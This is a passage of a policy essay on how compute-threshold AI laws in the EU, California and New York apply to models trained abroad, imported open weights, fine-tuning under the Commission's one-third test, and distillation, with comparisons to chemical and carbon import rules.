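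The Chinese companies in these cases went abroad to get access to chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, but the restrictions generally do not stop a Malaysian or Indonesian company from buying the chips and renting them to a Chinese customer. The *Financial Times* traced the growth of offshore training to April 2025, when the Trump administration tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It also reported that DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China, having stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export ban. DeepSeek would have had the same reason to leave as the other companies if they had gone abroad to escape safety rules.

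China's safety rules give Chinese companies little reason to train models abroad. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider trained the model. Alibaba must comply with them when it offers a chatbot to Chinese users, whether it trained the model in Hangzhou or in Johor, Malaysia.

American lawmakers have treated the practice as a gap in export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control foreign access to restricted chips over a network, as well as physical exports. Like the 2024 cloud proposal, such a rule would apply to the supplier of the computers, but its purpose is to deny computing power to certain customers, and it would not require anyone to test a model or report an accident.

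### Whether anyone trains abroad to avoid safety duties

No developer has been documented moving a training run to another country to escape a compute threshold. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company that did this would be unlikely to announce it, and the laws are new. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

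Training abroad to avoid these laws would achieve little, which is a reason to doubt that it happens often. A developer that wants European customers has the same duties under the AI Act wherever it trains, and a Californian developer remains a frontier developer under SB 53 even if it trains in Malaysia. To avoid the AI Act, a developer would have to give up the EU market. To avoid SB 53, the Californian developer would have to move the company itself, or at least have a separate foreign company do the training. It is uncertain whether using a separate company would work, because SB 53 also covers a person who "initiated" the training.

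Companies have responded to European rules by withholding products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about data protection, so it isn't evidence about the compute threshold. But it shows that when duties follow the market, a developer can respond as Meta did, by keeping its models out of that market without moving any training.

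Developers can also stay below a threshold in easier ways than moving abroad. Ansari describes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model that is already trained, and spending more compute when the model answers questions, which needs no additional training. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that lets the model reason for longer or make repeated attempts. How much these methods help depends on what a law counts. California and New York include the developer's later modifications in the total, but none of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses to answer questions.

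### When the threshold is too high

The largest known gap in the American laws concerns models trained in the United States. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the same on social media and added that many had used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the announcement.

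Anthropic is a Californian company, so SB 53 would cover these models if they were above the threshold. Because they are below it, the law does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases one of them. If a critical safety incident involves such a model, the law encourages but does not require the developer to report it. Anthropic may do both voluntarily, but a less careful company with an equally efficient model could choose not to.

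Anthropic's statement uses the word "most", so, as a reply to backslashN noted, it is consistent with the company's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. If even one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must meet all the duties for that model. A competitor that never crossed the threshold would have none of these duties, however capable its models were.

Lawmakers would not have expected this from outside estimates. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had usually been too high. In July, Crowell & Moring reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Such projections depend on whether developers keep using more compute for each new model and whether outsiders can estimate how much they use.

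A fixed threshold also covers less as training methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 5 × 10^25 after nine months, and 10^25 after about two and a half years. By then, the compute needed for the same capability would have fallen from the American threshold to the European one for developers in every country.

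The EU is better protected for now, because its threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. Anthropic has to meet the systemic-risk duties for a Claude model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations if it offers the model in Europe. For a model trained with less than 10^25, those duties apply only if the Commission designates it.

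California has a slow procedure for revising its definition. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, but the law changes only if the legislature acts on the recommendation. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the factors the department must consider, including whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The department collected public comments until June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

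Developers are discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Each laboratory would agree not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and it does not depend on where the model is trained. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a limit based on loss alone would miss improvements made there. To check the figure, an outside authority would also need access to the model or the developer's records, which is harder to get when the developer is abroad.

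## Bringing in finished model weights

A company can bring in a foreign AI model by downloading its weights from a public library such as Hugging Face, where the developer has uploaded them. The download doesn't pass through customs, and because the weights are usually free, trade statistics don't record them either. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and many of the most widely used come from China.

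### How widely firms use Chinese weights

Nobody keeps a register of users, so the available figures are indirect. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that models from Chinese developers made up about 17% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of those from American developers at about 16%. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, reported that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of its traffic over roughly the same period and reached nearly 30% in some weeks.

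Neither figure measures market share. A download counts the same whether a student tries the model for an afternoon or a company runs it for years, and OpenRouter's customers probably switch between models more readily than most businesses do.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives looked more closely at three companies in 2026. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told them that Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms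 to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb also says its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Both of Airbnb's statements may be true, since 80,000 exchanges could be a small part of what it does with AI.

An inspector can add up a chemical importer's invoices, but a firm that downloads free model weights has none. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, says a firm can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

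### One model from upload to sale

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a general-purpose model with 4 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. A software company in Canada downloads them, trains the model further with another 10^25 operations, builds it into a customer service assistant, and sells the assistant to hotels in the EU and the United States.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out who is responsible at each step. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

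| Step | Compute-triggered duties in the EU | Compute-triggered duties in California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | The developer has systemic-risk duties and needs an EU representative | None, because the model is below 10^26 operations |
| The Canadian firm downloads them | None for the firm | None |
| The firm trains the model further | Depends on how much compute it uses | None, because the total is still below 10^26 |
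| The firm builds the assistant | None for the firm, unless its training made it a provider | None |
| The firm sells the assistant | None for the firm, unless its training made it a provider or the developer had excluded the EU | None |

Uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The developer is the provider even if another company runs the repository.

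The duties also apply when a model enters the EU as part of a product. If a developer had supplied its model only to the Canadian firm, the Commission would consider the model placed on the EU market once the firm sold its assistant there. The developer would normally be the provider of the model, even if it had never dealt with anyone in Europe. The Canadian firm may have duties as the provider of the assistant, but those depend on what the assistant does, not on how much compute was used to train the model.

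The AI Act therefore still covers a model inside a chatbot, whereas REACH largely stops counting a plasticiser once it is part of a floor. But the duties for the model fall on a developer in China, not on an importer in the EU. Even if the Commission orders the developer to withdraw the model, copies firms have already downloaded will keep working.

The Commission takes the broader reading of the preamble on models used only inside a company, and lists using a model for essential internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. A foreign company that never releases its model is therefore less safe than the article's wording suggests. A firm that only downloads a published model and uses it for such processes doesn't become the provider, because the developer already is.

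The outcome under American law would change if training the original model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations. Its developer might then have duties in all three states, though it is doubtful that California's law applies to developers abroad. New York's law arguably covers even a model that a stranger downloaded and runs in Manhattan. The Canadian firm would still have no duties, because California's definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the developer itself used or intends to use, and the firm used only 10^25 operations.

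### When the developer excludes the EU

A developer can avoid being the provider of a model if it has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. A firm that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider instead.

Some developers already have such clauses. Tencent has released several of its Hunyuan models under a licence that does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea and forbids use there. Meta's terms for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models gave no rights to companies based in the EU but allowed people there to use products containing the models. Those terms probably fall short of the Commission's standard, because a developer also has to exclude use in products.

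An exclusion would matter more to the Canadian firm than any change it made to the model. Even if it changed nothing, the firm would become the provider of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. It would have to assess the systemic risks, document the training, and publish a summary of training data it had never seen. It would probably also be breaking the licence. A sensible firm would choose another model, and the rule may be useful mainly because it gives firms a reason to do so. Without the rule, a developer could remove its model from the act with one sentence in a licence while products containing the model were still sold in Europe.

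The Commission does not explain what makes an exclusion clear enough. A licence may forbid use in Europe while the repository lets anyone in Paris download the files, and a court could reasonably ask whether the developer meant the exclusion seriously.

### The one-third test for firms that adapt a model

Most firms that adapt a model do not become its provider. In the Commission's view, they do so only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute serves as the indicator:

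**The adapting firm becomes a provider if M > C ÷ 3**

Here M is the compute used for the adaptation and C is the compute used to train the original model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the final text with the earlier draft and notes that the fraction stayed the same but became an "indicative criterion", so the Commission can depart from it.

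In the example, M is 10^25 and C is 4 × 10^25. A third of C is about 1.33 × 10^25, so the Canadian firm stays below the limit and has no duties for the model. The Chinese developer remains responsible for the model it published, but not for what an unrelated firm did to it afterwards. So nobody has to document the extra training as a provider, although a model trained from scratch with slightly more compute would count as a systemic risk.

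The answer changes if the firm cannot be expected to know C and cannot estimate it, because the Commission then replaces C with a legal threshold. For an original model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10^25, and a third of it is about 3.3 × 10^24. The Canadian firm has used three times that amount, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It has the same systemic-risk duties as any other provider and needs an EU representative. Its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data only need to cover its own modification.

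In this case, then, not knowing the compute cuts the limit to a quarter. The carbon charge works similarly when a steel importer has no data from the mill. Unlike a steel importer, though, a firm that downloads free weights cannot press its supplier for data by threatening to buy elsewhere, because it is not buying anything.

Often the firm can estimate C. For many language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

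**C ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 4 × 10^25 operations. A firm adapting the model can count the parameters in the files it downloaded, but it depends on the developer for the number of tokens. The AI Act requires developers to tell downstream firms the number of parameters but not the training compute, which developers report only to the authorities. A developer could therefore meet all its duties without giving the adapting firm the compute figure that the test requires.

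The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so even an acceptable estimate may not settle a close case. If the true figure behind an estimate of 4 × 10^25 were 2.8 × 10^25, the limit would be a third of that, about 9.3 × 10^24, and the Canadian firm would be over it.

### What the test misses

Because the test is a fraction of the original compute, a model can cross the systemic-risk threshold without anyone having systemic-risk duties. Suppose the original model used 8 × 10^24 operations and a firm adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold. But the developer's own model was below it and the firm used less than a third of the original compute, so neither has those duties. If the firm had used 3 × 10^24, it would be a provider, and the Commission's rule on reusing existing weights would count the original training towards its total. In the first case,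 the Commission could still designate the model.

Several firms could also adapt a model in turn. If one adds 10^25 operations to the Chinese model and another adds 10^25 more, their combined training is half of the original, but each firm's training is less than a third of it. The guidelines have no rule for adding these amounts together, much as REACH does not add up the shipments of separate importers.

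Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, leaves even more compute uncounted. A developer must count the compute it used to generate private training examples, but not the compute that trained the model that produced them. Citing federal investigations, the House Homeland Security Committee accuses major Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American models in this way. If that is right, the compute totals for some Chinese models will leave out part of the training behind them.

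A more serious weakness is that a dangerous change can be very cheap. The committee puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars in computing. At $2.50 an hour, $5,000 would rent an H100, a common Nvidia training chip, for 2,000 hours. By the Commission's performance figures, that is about 3.6 × 10^21 operations, or roughly 0.01% of the operations used to train a model at 4 × 10^25.

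The Commission's broader standard helps here because removing safeguards could significantly change systemic risk, even if it takes little compute. Its guidelines also imply that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. But foreseeing them is of limited use after publication because developers then lose control of the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

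### The limits of the open-source exemption

Open-source developers have a narrow exemption. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the Chinese developer in the example could not use it.

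To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. It also treats charging for commercial use as monetisation, which ends the exemption, although a developer may sell optional support. The House committees found that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Developers that adopt such terms would lose the exemption in the EU.

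The exemption is unhelpful to a firm trying to find out about a model, because it removes the duty to inform those who build on the model. Developers of older models may also not have to provide anything yet, because those that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### A coding tool built on a Chinese model

In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. It did not announce that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but an independent developer identified the base model. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's reply, which congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

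A Cursor employee estimated that roughly a quarter of the training came from the base, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Anysphere's share would then be three times the base's, or nine times the one-third limit. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of the compute to its own additional training, about 5.7 times the base's share.

Moonshot's published figures show that Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on some 30 trillion tokens, which gives a rough total of 6 × 10^24 operations. Composer 2 would then come to about 2.4 × 10^25 and Composer 2.5 to about 4 × 10^25. On these numbers, the Chinese model was below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the American company Anysphere crossed it by adapting the model. Anysphere would have to meet the duties itself for any version it offers in the EU.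 It could argue that a coding model performs too narrow a set of tasks to be general-purpose, though the Commission counts code as language.

All these totals are below 10^26, so the American state laws would not apply. They may apply to Anysphere's next model, which the company says it is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. That would be around 4 × 10^26 operations by the same estimate.

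Composer 2 shows how little buyers may know about a model's origins, since customers learned where its base model came from only because an outsider worked it out. It is a poor example of a firm escaping regulation by importing weights, because Anysphere did most of the training and would probably be responsible under the EU's test.

### Bans on named models

The United States has banned some Chinese models from parts of its government. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, according to ETO, a research group that tracks AI laws. Contractors may not use it in their work for the department, although the defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and security testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in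 the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the ban also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A separate section of the act bans DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

The law firm Freshfields compares these provisions to the 2019 ban on Huawei equipment in federal contracts. Such a ban on AI models applies regardless of training compute, much as a REACH restriction applies regardless of tonnage.

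Wider proposals have made less progress. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would publicly list AI from four hostile countries and ban that AI from executive agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism (SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*). It does not appear to have become law. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban the import of AI technology developed in China. Congress has not passed the bill, which critics warned could make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime.

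The administration has also considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign companies. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article relaying Axios reporting, claims that a listing would effectively block American access to their technology. That is doubtful for open weights, because the list mainly restricts exports to listed companies, and anyone can still download models from Zhipu, which is already on it. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by October the government had not listed any developers over the copying allegations.

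Officials now seem more interested in discouraging the use of Chinese models than forbidding it. In November 2026 The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report that the administration was considering requiring companies that use these models to say so on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

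The House committees want to go further. Their 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and their origins.

The main objection is cost. Experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said that political pressure would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the committees themselves acknowledged in their letter to DoorDash that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months, although it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

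A ban by name is also easy to break by accident. A contractor that removes everything labelled DeepSeek may keep a tool that contains a renamed version, just as Composer 2's customers used Kimi without knowing it. And a purchasing ban doesn't stop people from downloading weights to do harm. The committees cite public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026.

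### Whether the integrator should be responsible

An integrator is a firm that builds someone else's model into its product. One reason to make it responsible for the model is that the EU can more easily enforce rules against it. The Canadian firm has customers, revenue and contracts in the EU, while the Chinese developer may have none of these. The firm also chose the model. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery says that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If he is right, a duty on integrators would make them take account of risks they can now leave to others. It would also be fairer to European developers, who have to meet the act's requirements for models they train themselves.

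However, an integrator knows very little about someone else's training run. It may not know how many operations the developer used, what data the model was trained on, or which tests it failed. A laptop importer has the same difficulty with flame retardants, but it can ask its supplier. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with any Chinese developer. Requiring a ten-person company to summarise the training data of a model it downloaded for free would effectively forbid the company from using it.

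A rule that made every firm assess the systemic risks of the weights it builds on would also duplicate work. If a thousand firms used the same weights, they would all have to run the same tests. Most would run them badly, since testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack takes specialists. Large companies could afford the testing, but small ones would probably move to a closed model whose provider did it.

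The integrator does have an advantage over someone who rents a model online because it holds the weights. It can test how the model behaves in its product, prevent updates from changing the version it tested, and record where it got the files. None of this requires knowledge of the training run, so these are reasonable duties even for a small firm. A bill of materials would make the record of the files' source useful to buyers, provided each firm in the supply chain passed it on.

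The one-third test already keeps the heavier duties away from small firms in most cases. If the original model has systemic risk and its compute is unknown, the fallback threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would take about 1.9 million hours on an H100, or nearly $5 million at $2.50 an hour. For models without systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^23 operations, which a firm could reach for about $47,000. A start-up that adapts a poorly documented model could therefore become a provider on a modest budget, though its duties would be limited to its own changes.

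To assess the original model's dangerous capabilities, it makes more sense to test each popular release once and publish the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has done something like this with Zhipu's model, which it identified as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. An integrator can read that finding before choosing a model, even if the developer tells it nothing.

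## Where the comparison between chemicals and AI models holds and where it fails

A few published works compare AI regulation with chemical or carbon regulation, but none seems to consider the gap for imported articles. The blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020) describes how firms might register systems such as facial recognition, test them by agreed methods and share the costs, as firms do under REACH. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites REACH as a precedent for national registers of advanced models. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes tradable permits for training compute but does not discuss a charge at the border. The property-by-property comparison that follows is therefore an inference from the two sets of rules.

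| Property | Chemical in an imported article | Carbon dioxide from a foreign steelworks | AI model trained abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a test of the import measure what the law counts? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the hazard arrive with the import? | Often | No | Yes |
| Does each further unit add to the count? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the import pass through customs? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who knows the quantity? | A supplier, perhaps several tiers away | The steelworks | The developer |
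| How many firms would have duties? | Many thousands | About 20,000 importers | Probably dozens of developers |

### What stays behind and what arrives

A laboratory can measure the plasticiser in a piece of vinyl flooring, but nobody can measure training compute in a finished model, because the file holds only the final weights and not the operations that adjusted them. A model trained on 16 trillion tokens takes up no more space than the same design trained on one trillion. Compute is therefore more like the carbon dioxide emitted in making steel than a substance of very high concern (SVHC) in a bicycle grip. It also resembles the solvent once used to clean circuit boards, which the members of the Montreal Protocol found no feasible way to police in imported electronics.

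The comparison with emissions fails because a model's hazard travels with it. A chromium-plated tap is harmless when it arrives, because the danger was to the workers at the plating bath. A model's dangerous abilities are in its weights, so if it can help someone break into a bank, it can do so in any country that has a copy. Process leakage in chemicals mainly causes the importing country to lose business, whereas in AI it can bring in the risk that the law was meant to control.

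This also lets regulators test what a finished model does, even though they cannot tell from it how much compute was used in training. Christoph makes a related point when he warns that "compute is not harm" and that permits would have to be combined with evaluations and incident reports.

### Estimating compute from outside

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes two operations. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

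Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published the details. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

**6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations**

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared this with a fuller calculation that included the extra work of processing long texts. That calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

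An outsider can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Developers typically achieve between 20% and 60% of peak speed. If the outsider knew that training took 70 days but not how efficiently the chips ran, the estimate would range from 2 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 operations. The whole range is above the EU's threshold and below the American one. According to Erben and colleagues, earlier research found that the two methods' estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

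The errors can be much larger for models with an unusual design. The estimate of 6 × 10^24 operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is below the EU's threshold, counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Counting all of the roughly one trillion parameters in the file would give 1.8 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold.

Outsiders usually don't know a closed model's parameter count or the number of tokens it was trained on. They can try to infer compute from the model's performance, but this overestimates the compute of any developer that trains more efficiently than its rivals. This may partly explain why public estimates for Claude models were usually too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than other developers', though it cannot see their figures.

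Outside estimates are accurate enough to identify many open models that are clearly above or below a threshold. For closed models, a regulator needs the developer's records and a way to check them. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report both kinds of estimate, so that mismatches are visible, and protecting employees who expose false figures. Cloud companies could also confirm how much computing a customer used, but the study found it unclear whether the AI Act authorizes anyone to demand that data.

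### Copies, customs and the number of firms

REACH counts the amount of a substance over a year, while a compute threshold counts the computation used to train one model. Importing a second container of flooring therefore brings in more plasticiser, but copying a model adds nothing to its training compute. Copies are easy to make. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which takes under two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. One firm with that copy and enough chips could serve customers throughout a country.

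Yearly tonnage per importer therefore has no counterpart in AI, which removes one weakness of chemical law. Four bicycle importers can each stay below one tonne of an SVHC, but four firms that download the same model cannot divide its training compute among them. (Firms that adapt a model one after another can still divide the compute they add.)

Because a model is easy to copy, the first download may be the only import that matters. When inspectors find phthalates in a shipment of shoes, customs can hold the next shipment. Once someone in the country has a copy of a model, nobody needs to import it again, and the first download never passed through customs. European inspectors had good results with goods they stopped before release, but those results depended on a physical border.

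AI regulators have far fewer firms to deal with than chemical regulators do. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. There should be even fewer developers, since most release several models. In the United States, EPA expected its PFAS reporting rule to apply to more than 127,000 small importers of articles. A regulator can identify and write to every large AI developer. The developer also knows how it trained the model, whereas a laptop importer may be several suppliers away from the company that mixed the plastic.

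That advantage depends partly on where lawmakers set the threshold. In 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, because the lower figure would cover too many models for the authorities to assess properly. According to IT之家, Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point for California's law but has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most. Anthropic's disclosure that a threshold of 10^26 would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026 makes the lower figure more convincing. Applying the 10^25 threshold only to large developers would ease the shortage of assessors without exempting efficient, highly capable models.

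### How abilities cross a border without the weights

The simplest way to use a foreign model without importing it is over the internet. The weights stay on a server abroad, and only the user's questions and the model's answers cross the border. Similarly, a clothing company could send cloth to a foreign mill to be bleached and returned, benefiting from the bleach without importing any.

A rule that counted only domestic training or imported weights would not cover this case. The EU avoids that problem by treating online access as a way of placing a model on the market. It is harder to cover a foreign contractor that uses a model privately to write software and then sells the software in Europe. The customer receives code that may be better, or more dangerous, because of the model, but nobody has offered the model itself to anyone in the EU.

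Abilities can also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student doesn't have to discover everything the teacher learned from a much larger body of data. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using about 3% of the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the same ratio may not hold for the most advanced models.

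Suppose a foreign teacher model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and a developer uses 5 × 10^24 to train a student model on its answers. Neither the European nor the American count includes the teacher's training, so the student is below both thresholds even if it has acquired many of the teacher's abilities.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about ten times when one model learns from another. With the full correction, the student model would count as 5 × 10^25 operations and exceed the EU's threshold. The EU's carbon charge similarly adds the emissions from making iron to those of the mill that rolls it into sheet.

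But the emissions from making a tonne of iron can be assigned to that tonne, which a mill uses only once. A teacher model can train a thousand students without being used up, so there is no obvious share of its compute to assign to each. The factor of ten is also a rough upper estimate, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure these savings. A more basic difficulty, raised by Erben and colleagues, is that an auditor may not be able to tell whether a dataset contains text written by a model, or which model wrote it. A correction for distillation would therefore depend on developers disclosing it.

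### Which remedies carry over

A duty on market entry is the remedy that transfers most easily to AI models. It applies wherever the data centre is, much as a REACH restriction covers flooring wherever it was made. Rules tied to the data centre are easier to escape. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centres encourage firms to move their computing to another state or country, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) raises the same concern about regulating cloud companies. The latter also calls for research into how far firms would go to avoid oversight, so the size of the effect is unknown. A duty on market entry doesn't cover models that a foreign company uses only for itself, and its force depends on how much the developer wants access to the market.

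A local representative solves a smaller problem. McKernon and colleagues explain that when companies register, they name an agent who can accept legal papers, which makes it possible to take them to court. A foreign developer's representative likewise gives a regulator someone to serve with legal papers, but does not give the regulator any training records and cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

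A declaration included with the product should work better for models than it has for chemicals. In the European pilot inspections, most suppliers had not passed on the name of the SVHC in an article. A developer could list the training compute, the data sources and the names of any teacher models in a file beside the weights, and everyone who downloaded the model would receive the same file. It would also give firms the compute figure they need to know whether adapting the model makes them responsible under the Commission's guidelines.

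But anyone can delete the file and rename the model. McKernon and colleagues propose a partial solution, requiring firms that use an advanced model to check that its developer has registered it with the government. A register could store a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that a firm could confirm its copy matched the entry. However, even a slight change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so a modified model would need its own entry. The check would help honest firms but do little to stop anyone trying to hide a model's origin.

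Default values are a promising option for AI models. Under the carbon charge, a steel importer without data from the mill must use a default figure, which is usually unfavourable. An AI regulator could presume that a model was above the compute threshold if its developer declared no compute and the model performed as well as others known to be above it. The developer could rebut the presumption by producing its records. A developer that had stayed below the threshold through efficiency would have to do some paperwork to prove it, which seems a reasonable burden for a large company.

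The presumption would be less effective for models with open weights than for those whose developers sell access, because firms that download weights for free cannot press the developer for records.

Tests of the finished model cover the most cases because they measure the hazard directly. They work the same way whether the developer trained the model in Malaysia or Oregon, used 10^24 or 10^26 operations, or distilled it from another company's model. They also work for open weights, which customs officers can't intercept, because a regulator can download them as easily as anyone else.

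A model can't be tested until it exists, though, while a developer can estimate training compute before training begins. This is partly why Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as a first filter. Test results would then determine which safeguards a model needs. A test can also underestimate what a model will do in use, because a model becomes more capable when its users give it tools such as web search or a programming environment, as Epoch AI points out. Additional training can change the result too. In Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions, while o1, which probably started from GPT-4o and received a little more training to reason at length, scored 77%.

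Another option, which Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, is for the law to cover large AI developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. A company could not then escape its duties by making one model efficient enough to fall below a threshold. However, the regulator would have to establish how large a foreign company's AI business was, which may be no easier than establishing how much compute was used to train one model.

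None of these remedies is enough alone, but some support each other. Market entry determines who has the duty, regulators can use declared compute to decide where to look first, and tests can catch models for which the compute figure is missing or misleading. The EU already has parts of all three. The largest difficulty is checking records in a country whose government has no reason to help.

### Certifying countries instead of models

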